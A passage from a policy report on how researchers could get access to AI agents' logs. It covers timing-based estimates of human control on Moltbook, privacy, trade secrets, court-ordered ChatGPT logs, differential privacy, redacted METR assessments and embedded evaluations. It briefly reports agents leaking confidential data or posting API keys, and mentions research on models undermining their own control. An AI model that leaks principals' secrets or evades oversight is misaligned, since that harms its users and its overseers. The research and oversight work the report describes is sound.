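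Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, while one that a person prompted would not. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.3.

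Li counted values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced:

| Group | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts that posted or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The unclassified accounts had fewer than five posts, too few for the method. The often-quoted 54.8% therefore describes fewer than one in five accounts.

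Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so nobody can calculate the method's error rate, but it is probably high. An agent that wakes every four hours may sometimes find nothing worth posting. If the gaps between its posts were 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours, the coefficient would be about 1.15, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced even though no person had intervened. The method could also miss human influence, because a person could schedule prompts at regular times, as Li acknowledges.

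*Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, provides further evidence against reading irregular timing as a sign of a person, because it shows that automated activity can also come in irregular bursts. Of the 100 most active accounts still in use at the end of the study, 99 had irregular timing. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could have done by hand. The study included comments, whereas Li used only posts, so the two sets of coefficients are not directly comparable.

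Li's main check uses an outage that began on January 31, 2026, after a security breach. Owners had to reconnect their agents before they could post again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. This conflicts with Li's explanation elsewhere that the share of accounts with regular timing was high in the first few days because scheduled agents resumed before people did. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

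The results also depend on the period studied. Regular accounts made up 9.2% of the accounts Li could classify just before and during the outage, but 47.9% in the days after the restart. Extending the study from ten to fourteen days lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points among accounts already in the data, because accounts that had seemed regular became less so.

Other evidence of human control is more direct. The breach revealed that about 17,000 people's accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of about 88 each. Journalists found that the breach let outsiders post as any agent. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, often seconds apart on the same posts, which suggests a coordinated operation.

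It may be impossible to tell whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own or on its owner's instructions. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that a private instruction from the owner could have produced any post an agent writes by itself. They allow one partial exception. If an agent reacts to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted on its own, but a slower reaction doesn't show whether it did.

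Even "autonomous" agents follow files in which their owners set the agents' personality, interests and rules for posting, so a post that no person prompted may still reflect the owner's wishes. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure more cautiously, treating regular timing only as "consistent" with automation. Li's 15.3% is likewise best read as the share of frequent posters with regular timing. Treating it as a measure of automation requires an assumption about how agents behave, as does TRM's estimate of agents' payments.

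### What wrong labels cost

Suppose researchers want to know whether models with higher cooperation scores keep more of their promises. They have many records, each labelled with a model, but only a fraction p of the labels are correct.

Let x be a model's test score. In correctly labelled records, the average rate of kept promises is a + bx, where b is the true slope, the increase in kept promises for each extra point on the test. In the other records the average is c, whatever the score of the model on the label. The average over all records labelled with a model that scores x is then:

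p(a + bx) + (1 − p)c = [pa + (1 − p)c] + pbx

The part in square brackets is the same for every model, so the observed slope is pb, or p times the true slope. If one model really keeps 70% of its promises and another keeps 90%, the true difference is 20 points. If half the labels are wrong and the mislabelled agents keep 80%, the researchers will see 75% and 85%, a difference of 10 points.

Detecting a smaller slope takes more records. The statistical error in a slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. To keep the observed slope equally large relative to its error, √n must grow by a factor of 1/p, so n must grow by 1/p²:

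| Share of correct labels (p) | Observed slope | Records needed | If 500 would do with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 1 times | 500 |
| 0.8 | 0.8b | 1.6 times | about 780 |
| 0.5 | 0.5b | 4 times | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1b | 100 times | 50,000 |

This calculation assumes that:

- the relation between score and conduct is a straight line
- the share of correct labels is the same for every model
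- outcomes in mislabelled records have nothing to do with the score on the label
- outcomes vary about as much around their average whatever the share of correct labels
- the records are independent of each other

The assumption about mislabelled records matters most. If most of the wrong labels mix up two versions of the same model that behave alike, the slope will shrink less. If simple scripts that always deliver are recorded as the model with the highest score, the measured slope could be steeper than the true one. Collecting more records would not correct that error, and would make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

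The deals are also unlikely to be independent of one another. A thousand deals by one agent contain less information than a thousand by different agents, and a study of six models has only six test scores, however many deals it includes.

Researchers could estimate p by asking operators to confirm the model behind a random sample of records. Dividing the observed slope by p would correct its size but enlarge its error by the same factor, so they would still need the larger sample. Better labels may be cheaper than more records. Under these assumptions, 1,000 records with confirmed models are about as informative as 100,000 records of which one in ten is labeled correctly.

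*Behind the Prompt* offers a loose parallel from Moltbook, where it trained a model to predict which posts agents would upvote. The model's accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.586 (guessing would score 0.5) when half its training data was replaced with data from accounts with weaker signs of being established and verified. Those accounts were not necessarily mislabelled, so the result does not test the formula, but it shows that adding doubtful accounts can make a dataset less useful.

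### Surveillance and anonymous use

Better identifiers would help others besides researchers. A buyer could avoid an agent that had cheated before, and *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that linking an action to an agent's user, developer and deployer would make it easier to hold someone accountable. Honest agents might also gain access to more websites, as the difference between the imitation and the genuine Claude fetcher suggests.

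The same identifiers could expose the people behind the agents. If a person's agent used one identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records to learn what that person bought, read and asked about. People can visit many websites without giving a name, and may want their agents to do the same when looking up a medical condition or a divorce lawyer. Web Bot Auth does not provide anonymous authentication. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Lugoloobi and colleagues raise a similar concern about model names, because an attacker who knows the model can choose tricks known to work on it.

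An identifier need not name a person or work everywhere. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one domain, from global ones that work across the internet. With a local identifier, a marketplace could recognise a returning seller without letting other websites track it. Researchers studying that marketplace would lose little, though they could not trace an agent that cheated in one market and moved to another.

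Operators could also reveal less about the owner. To exclude dealings within one company, researchers need to know only whether the two agents had different owners, and a marketplace that knows both owners could answer yes or no. The model version reveals little about any individual if many people use it. Sharing it with researchers after the deal, instead of with every website beforehand, would also give attackers less information to exploit.

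Making identifiers voluntary protects anonymous use only if websites continue to admit agents without them. Web Bot Auth makes signing optional, but each website decides how to treat unsigned requests. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries were responsible for most refusals of declared agents, so those companies could make signing necessary for much of the web by changing their policies. Voluntary schemes also give researchers an unrepresentative sample, because operators with something to hide are less likely to sign.

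Identification is most justified when an agent's actions can seriously affect someone else. Chan and co-authors consider IDs most warranted for agents that make financial transactions or contact real people. A rule like this would cover the purchase of the mixer but not an agent that only read about mixers. It would also cover most of the dealings researchers want to compare with cooperation tests, since bargaining and payment both involve another party with something to lose.

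## Personal data and business secrets in agent logs

A company that holds agents' logs can have good reasons not to share them, both to protect the privacy of the people in the logs and to keep firms' business secrets. In the mixer example, suppose the bakery's owner told the purchasing agent that the machine had to arrive by the 20th because of an operation the next day. The operation is personal data, and the $1,500 price ceiling is a business secret.

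Deleting the remark about the operation would protect the owner without harming a study of bargaining. The bakery would also be safer if its price ceiling were deleted, but researchers could then no longer work out how the two sides divided the gain. If the log were released two years later, the old ceiling would probably be useless to a dealer, but the operation would be as private as ever. Some facts are both personal data and business secrets. What a self-employed baker's business can afford, for example, is also what the baker can afford.

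### Two principals in every transcript

Suppose a student's agent sells her bicycle to a nurse's agent. The student's agent gives her address and mentions that she is leaving the city on Friday. The nurse's agent says that he works nights and can only come before noon. If the student gives her log to researchers, she also gives them the nurse's working hours. She can consent to sharing her own data, but not his or that of a flatmate whose phone number her agent passed on.

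Without the nurse's messages, the log would be a list of offers with no answers. A study that relies on consent therefore needs it from both principals. If 40% of principals agree and each decides independently, both sides will agree in only 16% of negotiations (0.4 × 0.4). If 70% agree, both sides will agree in 49%. Those who agree may also bargain more fairly than those who refuse.

A marketplace can ask everyone for consent at registration, and an organiser that recruits both sides, as Anthropic did for Project Deal, can ask before trading starts. When two agents deal directly through a protocol, there may be no one who knows both principals. Researchers working with the bakery would have to approach the dealer, who would then learn that the bakery was sharing their correspondence.

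One compromise is to replace the other side's messages with codes, such as "refused $1,200; proposed $1,500 with warranty". Researchers could still study the bargaining, but not whether the wording was misleading.

### Agents disclose more than they should

Principals who agree to share a transcript may not know what is in it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports tests that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran jointly in 2026. The institutes gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. Nobody tried to trick the agents. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three models, for 720 runs in all.

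In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company, Volono Labs, and send everyone a summary of the previous one. The notes also included a reminder, meant only for the agent's own side, to consider suing Volono Labs. In another task, a pushy customer asked who supplied a delayed laptop and at what price, and the agent was not allowed to say.

The institutes looked for five kinds of failure:

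- failing to recognise sensitive data, such as a password
- giving information to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit rule about handling data
- retrieving or passing on more than the task required
- using systems or records outside the task

In their combined results, the agent failed at least one safety criterion in 287 (42%) of the 678 runs they could score for safety. Agents that did the job well often failed on safety too. In the Singapore institute's runs of the laptop task, two models met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe.

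The choice of model made a large difference. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully safe in 119 of 120 runs across the two institutes, but on the Korean tasks it was fully safe in only 60 of 106 scored runs.

These figures don't show how often agents leak secrets while bargaining with each other. A language model played the user and also judged the runs, and the agents mostly wrote to simulated people or posted in shared channels. The institutes also got different results from the same tasks. The safest model completed 58.3% of the Singapore tasks correctly and safely in one institute's environment and 35.0% in the other's.

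The tests still suggest two risks for anyone preparing logs for research. The dealer's copy of a negotiation could contain a secret that the bakery's agent revealed without the owner's knowledge. The bakery's own log could contain staff records that its agent opened while looking for the delivery address. A company that checked only the messages between the agents would miss those records.

Agents have also posted secrets publicly. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found email addresses, network addresses, API keys and login tokens. Software uses these keys and tokens like passwords to access accounts. They report that such material stayed up without moderation. Researchers who copy the site may also copy the keys, and deleting the original post does not delete those copies.

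An owner can cancel a leaked key so that copies of it no longer work, but has no similar remedy for a leaked home address. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the agent identifiers in their dataset are pseudonyms that do not correspond to individual people. An email address in the text of a post could still identify an agent's owner, so researchers need to check the text as well as the account names.

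### Why deleting names fails in a small market

Suppose a marketplace deletes the names from its records and releases an entry showing that a bakery in a certain county bought a large dough mixer in March for $1,400 and received it on the 21st, three days late. The county has 40 bakeries. Ten are big enough to need such a mixer, and three of those bought one that spring. Only one of the three had a delivery on the 21st, so a neighbour who saw the van could name the buyer.

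The dealer could do so even more easily by looking up the price and date in its own books. If the release included the bakery's instructions, the dealer would then learn the $1,500 ceiling. Deleting names cannot hide one side's instructions from the other, because each side has its own record of the deal.

The marketplace could make the entry vaguer by giving a region instead of a county, a quarter instead of a date and a price band instead of a price. To preserve the evidence of a broken promise, it could record "three days late" without either date. It could also release an entry only if at least ten deals shared the same values. But if it sells only four large mixers a year, it could never release an entry about them under that rule.

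### Rules on research use in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. It protects sole traders and employees whose details appear in a company's messages, but not companies as such. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A university may be able to rely on a task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests if these outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

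The GDPR also makes it easier to reuse existing data for scientific research. It treats research as compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting the data if researchers use safeguards, such as taking only the data they need and replacing names with codes where possible. European researchers may therefore not need consent from both principals, but they do need a legal ground that covers both. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information.

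Data with names replaced by codes is still personal data for a company that can reverse the process. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. In a market as small as the one for large mixers, many recipients could identify them.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, though some states, such as California, have privacy laws of their own. Federally funded research on people must follow the Common Rule, which normally requires informed consent and approval from an ethics board. The rule exempts some studies of existing records, including those that use public information and those in which researchers record the data so that nobody can readily identify the people in it.

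The Stored Communications Act generally bars services that carry messages for the public from disclosing their content, but allows disclosure if either the sender or the recipient consents. So the student's consent could be enough to release the nurse's messages as well. It is unclear whether the act covers agent marketplaces, and even if it does, a lawful release could still break a promise made to the nurse.

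### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI has tested some of the arguments for withholding logs. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. According to The Decoder, OpenAI objected that the logs often ran to more than 5,000 words and might include addresses or passwords. OpenAI offered 20 million conversations with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted these as a start.

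In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties can use the data.

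Stein also found that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. According to the article, when the holder of the logs runs the search, the other side may be unable to check that the results are complete or test another hypothesis. Researchers who receive only a provider's own statistics have the same problem.

The sample OpenAI produced in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, an average of over 900 per conversation. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) quote Wang calling the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web domains. Similarly, if a tool deleted every name, date and number from the record of a negotiation, researchers could no longer tell who had offered what.

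The publishers also dispute that the sample is representative. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy and says its access controls were meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant data. It adds that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in a lawsuit, but that this set no precedent.

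In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. The order, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, required the parties to agree on a way to protect users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking copied text. No one can recreate such logs once the system changes, which is a reason to preserve agents' logs even before researchers have access to them.

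The orders give little direct help to research on agents. Courts give evidence to the parties in a case, not to outside researchers. The 20 million conversations come from the consumer version of ChatGPT, while software that uses OpenAI's models usually connects through its API. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs.

The court's reasoning may not apply to agent logs either. Stein noted that ChatGPT users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily. That argument is weaker for the dealer's half of the transcript in the mixer example, because the dealer never chose the bakery's model provider.

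### Publishing only totals

A provider can avoid sharing conversations by publishing only aggregates, as Microsoft's researchers did with their 13.5 million conversations. Aggregates can show, for example, what share of negotiations ended in a deal or whether one model paid more than another, but not which dealings belong together.

Suppose 100 agents make ten promises each and break 100 of the 1,000. Every agent may have broken one promise, or ten agents may have broken all of theirs. In the second case, a buyer could avoid nearly all the trouble by learning which agents those ten are. A researcher has to link the records of each agent's dealings to tell the two cases apart.

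Many cooperation tests measure what a model does after its partner has cheated. To study this behaviour in real use, researchers need to see a pair of agents' dealings in the order they happened. A provider could calculate some measures itself, such as how often two agents deal again after one breaks a promise, but researchers would have to decide in advance what to ask for.

A provider could instead give each agent a random code used only in that dataset. Researchers could then follow relationships without seeing names. But a history of linked deals is easier to recognise than a single deal. For example, many bakeries buy flour every month, but few also bought a mixer in March and had an oven repaired in April.

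Totals can expose individuals too. Suppose a marketplace reports 412 late deliveries nationwide and 409 from dealers outside a certain town. If only one dealer sells from that town, anyone can work out that that dealer was late three times.

### Noise for differential privacy

Differential privacy protects against this kind of subtraction. The data holder adds random noise to each figure, so that any published result is almost as likely with a given principal's records as without them. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy setting. When ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

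For a count, the holder can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The amount of noise depends on Δ, the most that one principal's records can change the count:

scale = Δ / ε

standard deviation = √2 × scale

Suppose a marketplace publishes the number of late deliveries with ε set to 0.5. If each principal adds at most one record, the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. If each may add fifty, the scale is 50 / 0.5 = 100 and the standard deviation is about 141. The table shows the noise as a share of the true count:

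| True number of late deliveries | One record per principal | Up to fifty per principal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8% | 141% |
| 1,000 | 0.28% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 0.28% |

Therefore, only a large marketplace could publish accurate totals if its customers traded often. Business agents may deal with the same suppliers every week, so researchers would probably face something closer to the fifty-record case.

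The marketplace could add less noise by protecting each deal instead of each principal, because Δ would then be 1 however often people traded. But a principal with fifty deals would have no practical protection for their whole history, because the guarantee would weaken to a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion.

Each further answer also weakens the privacy protection. If researchers ask for ten counts from the same records and the marketplace divides the ε of 0.5 equally among them, each standard deviation becomes ten times as large, about 28 or 1,414. Researchers should therefore choose their most important questions first. The method adds noise to numbers, so it does not help with releasing the text of a negotiation.

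### What a disclosed price limit costs

The mixer sold for $1,400, which was $100 below the bakery's limit. Suppose the bakery plans to buy ten more from the same dealer under the same limit. If the dealer learns the limit, it could refuse anything below $1,490. The bakery would then pay $90 more per mixer, or $900 more for the ten.

The dealer has more to lose, because it sells to many customers. If they all learned that it would accept $1,250, they could refuse to pay more than $1,260. If the dealer would otherwise have charged $1,400, it would lose $140 per sale, or $28,000 on 200 sales. These are worst cases, since either side could find someone else to deal with, but they show why a firm might refuse to release even one number.

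Converting the limits into a percentage does not necessarily hide them. The bakery kept 40% of the $250 between the two limits. If a study published that percentage for this sale, the dealer could combine it with the price and its own floor. With c as the bakery's ceiling:

(c − 1,400) / (c − 1,250) = 0.4, so c = 1,500

An average over several hundred sales would not let the dealer do this.

Both EU and US law protect information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A price limit in an agent's instructions could qualify. A firm could lose this protection by giving its price limits to researchers without conditions, so it has reason to insist on a confidentiality agreement even with researchers it trusts.

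### Terms of use and competition law

Many websites forbid automated collection in their terms of use. In 2022 a US appeals court found that collecting data from public LinkedIn pages probably did not violate the main federal law against hacking. But a lower court later held that hiQ, the company collecting the data, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Researchers who copy agents' public posts could face a similar contract claim.

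In the EU, research organisations may copy works and databases for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a website's terms cannot remove this right. But the right is an exception only to copyright and database protection, so researchers must still follow the GDPR. Even businesses that want to donate their own logs may have promised a supplier or marketplace to keep the messages confidential.

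Competition law matters when researchers pool records from rival sellers. Competitors can break the law by exchanging their pricing plans, even if they never agree on a price. Even if researchers don't pass the records on, their results could reveal those plans. If a study of two dealers reports that their lowest acceptable prices average $1,300, the dealer whose lowest price is $1,250 can work out that the other's is $1,350. With more dealers, each could work out only the average of the others' lowest prices.

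Until 2023, US authorities had guidance on when competitors could safely share price data. It was written for health care but widely used elsewhere. A third party had to manage the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, none with more than a quarter of the weight. Since the guidance was withdrawn, meeting these conditions no longer guarantees safety. The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, a rent-software company, would let the company train its models on landlords' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

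### Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment

Companies can also let outsiders see their secrets but not publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what it received, including data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. None of this concerns dealings between agents, but researchers who studied a provider's agent logs could face the same restriction on publishing.

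Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

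Redactions don't always affect the evidence this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The November redactions led to a dispute with a UK House of Commons committee, which asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish material does not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for a copy by December 11.

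Byrne's distinction is sound. Anthropic's reason justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a committee that keeps the report confidential. The company could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but that would justify letting only a few people read the report under supervision, not keeping it from the whole committee.

A second reading would also be useful because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might weigh it differently, but the public version does not contain enough information for them to do so.

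### Testing the reasons for refusal

A reason to withhold a transcript from the public may not justify withholding it from everyone, or forever. The table shows whether each reason still applies under three alternatives to public release. One is secure analysis, in which researchers work with the records in a controlled system, for example through on-premises access, and take out only approved results.

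| Reason for refusal | Delay | Aggregation | Secure analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Little help | Works for large groups, especially with noise | Limits exposure, but researchers still need a legal ground |
| Leaked keys and passwords | Works once owners cancel them | Works | Works if the holder removes them first |
| Price limits | Works once the limits are out of date | Works with many firms | Works |
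| Instructions still in use | Works only after the firm replaces them | Hides the wording that researchers may need | Works |
| Competition law | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk if enough firms contribute | Works if rivals see only safe results |
| Terms of use or confidentiality promises | No help unless they expire | Depends on the wording | Needs permission from the other party |
| Helping rival AI developers | Works as methods become outdated | Protects details but leaves less to check | Lets selected outsiders check |

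Delaying the release of a log protects the numbers in it better than the rules. A ceiling of $1,500 will go out of date when prices change, but an instruction to accept the third offer if it is within 5% of the limit could be useful to a counterparty for years. A company might reasonably release old prices while keeping such instructions in a secure system.

Personal data is the hardest case, because it becomes barely less sensitive with time and aggregation removes the links between dealings. Secure analysis preserves those links and lets only a few people read the records. It exposes the nurse to far less risk than a public release would, but the nurse's consent is still needed where the law or a promise requires it.

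Terms of use are a weak reason for a company to withhold agent logs if it wrote those terms itself, because it can make an exception for researchers. They are a better reason when the company has promised confidentiality to someone else. Future contracts could include permission for research, which would be easier than asking thousands of customers later.

Cost is also a weak reason to withhold logs, at least as far as staff time is concerned. The News Plaintiffs quote an estimate by OpenAI's witness that removing personal details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer working on it a fifth of the time. That is three or four days' work, not counting computing costs or any repairs needed if the tool removes too much.

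A company may also fear embarrassment, for example if its agent regularly made delivery promises that contradicted the company's own schedule. Secure analysis does not remove this fear, and a company that checks results for secrets could use that check to suppress an unwelcome finding. Researchers can limit this risk by agreeing in advance with the company on what counts as a secret and by keeping the right, which METR had, to tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions.

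## How researchers could be given access

Researchers and the holders of agents' records must agree on what counts as a secret, who picks the records, which fields stay in them, who may publish the results and whether anyone else can check those results. These terms depend on how the researchers get the records.

Under open release, anyone can download the records, as with *AgentLogs*. Release on request requires an application form, as with the AI Village data. Users can also donate their own logs. A research interface lets approved researchers retrieve records from the holder's system with their own programs. Alternatively, the holder can run the queries, so that researchers send in questions or code and receive only the results. With on-premises access, researchers study the records at the holder's site. Courts can also order holders to hand over records, and regulators can use their legal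 powers to obtain them, as with the records used in the study of the London Stock Exchange.

| Route | Who chooses the records | Fields that survive | Who may publish | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Holder, or whoever collected them | Those considered safe for everyone to see | Anyone, within the licence | Yes |
| Release on request | Holder, who also picks the applicants | Usually more than in an open release | Researchers, under the holder's terms | Only other approved applicants |
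| Donation by users | Users who volunteer | The donor's side, and the other side's messages if the donor has a copy | Researchers, as far as donors agreed | Only if donors agreed to further sharing |
| Research interface | Researchers, from what the holder offers | Those the holder built in | Researchers, under the holder's terms | Others with access, while the records last |
| Queries run by the holder | Researchers write the rule, holder applies it | Any field can enter the calculation, but only results come out | Researchers, usually after the holder checks the output | Only if the holder runs the code again |
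| On-premises access | Holder, unless researchers can demand more | Nearly all, but only inside | Researchers, after redaction | Rarely |
| Compulsion by law | Court, regulator or statute | Those the order covers | Depends on the law and on secrecy orders | Usually only others with the same legal right |

The access routes that preserve the most detail mostly let the fewest people check the work. A researcher who reads complete transcripts inside a company may describe them accurately, but readers have to take the description on trust. Readers of a study based on open data can repeat its counts, though the data may lack the principals' instructions. Researchers could combine the two by publishing a result from open data and then testing it against fuller records on a company's premises.

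### Three proposals from 2024

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) describes how AI companies could share data on the use of their products. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, published it in August 2024. Nicholas complained that companies let outsiders probe their models for flaws but showed them almost nothing about what people did with those models. At the time, no major AI company was publicly known to have given outside researchers its chat logs.

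Nicholas proposed three remedies. Users could donate their logs through a company's interface, a download or a browser extension. Companies could publish statistics on use in sensitive areas such as health care, partly in answer to questions from experts. They could also give researchers direct access, for example through a data clean room, which is a monitored system where outsiders can analyse records without taking the raw data away.

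The terms of the proposed access matter as much as the technology. Nicholas argues that companies may vet researchers for privacy and security, but should not have final approval of a paper, forbid researchers from discussing their findings, or stop them from showing the data to peer reviewers under safeguards. Neutral third parties would help approve projects. Under these terms, a company could not block the publication of a finding that its agents broke promises.

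The proposals were written for consumer chatbots. Nicholas left out business-to-business services because their trade secrets raise separate problems, and those problems are central for agents that bargain with suppliers. Donation also works less well when a conversation has two principals. Nicholas notes that Facebook users can download every comment they have made but not the posts they were commenting on. A download from the bakery's agent could likewise include its offers but not the dealer's replies.

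WildChat, a donation project that Nicholas describes, suggests a way around this. It gave people free use of OpenAI models that normally cost money, and in return they agreed to donate their conversations. A university could offer free negotiating agents on the same terms to buyers and sellers in a second-hand market. Whenever both parties to a sale used one, the researchers would have both sides' instructions and messages, with their consent. People who accept a free agent may care less about privacy than other traders do, or have less at stake.

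*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, appeared the same month. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers' programmes and interviewed researchers. They found that developers decided who got access and could favour projects that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. None of the six developers shared information on usage trends.

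Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent body select researchers and authorise access. In one version, a review board would only advise, and the developer could still refuse. They think a law may be necessary, partly because the UK government's AI Safety Institute had failed to get the early access to models that companies had promised it. They also want researchers to keep collecting data from users even if companies share their own, so that outsiders can check one against the other. On social media, data collected from users had proved more reliable than what platforms supplied through research interfaces.

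Their report also describes a practical way for the holder to run queries for researchers. Researchers write their analysis code using invented data in the same format as the real records. The holder then runs the code on the real records and returns the results. For agent logs, this would let a researcher count late deliveries by model without reading the negotiations. But invented data contain only the oddities the holder thought to include. If real sellers sometimes record a delivery twice, the code might count it twice, and the researcher would have no raw records to check.

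The third proposal would protect researchers who test AI systems without asking the company first. Terms of service often forbid such tests, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. The paper asks companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, so that a company could not just favour people it knew.

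A safe harbour would help researchers who create their own records, for instance by sending their agents to buy from other people's agents and noting which sellers deliver. They would still need the marketplace's permission, because a promise from the model's provider does not bind the marketplace or the sellers. A safe harbour also gives nobody a right to read logs.

### What companies have adopted since

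Companies have taken up parts of the first two proposals. In 2024, only ChatGPT among the main chatbots Nicholas checked let users download their conversations, but Claude and Gemini now do too. OpenAI and Anthropic have published statistics on how people use their chatbots, and Anthropic has run its pilot with outside research groups on the use of Claude. These measures mostly concern people talking to a chatbot, so they do little to help research on agents that deal with each other.

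The larger change is that outsiders now work inside AI companies. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, and when assessors may publish. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

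Apollo Research considers it essential that its agreement allows it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then tell whether it looked and found nothing or was unable to look. The access covers training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. A study of customers' agents would need a different agreement.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed by the programme, which they think falls far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI acting voluntarily, but concludes that the pilots do not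 fulfil that pledge. Employee-level access would matter to anyone studying logs, because an employee who finds a gap in a dataset can often look for the missing records, whereas an outside evaluator with a defined scope has to ask for them.

There has been less progress on the general safe harbour. OpenAI's new agreements cover organisations that it accepted and do not protect researchers with ordinary accounts.

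### Six days inside OpenAI

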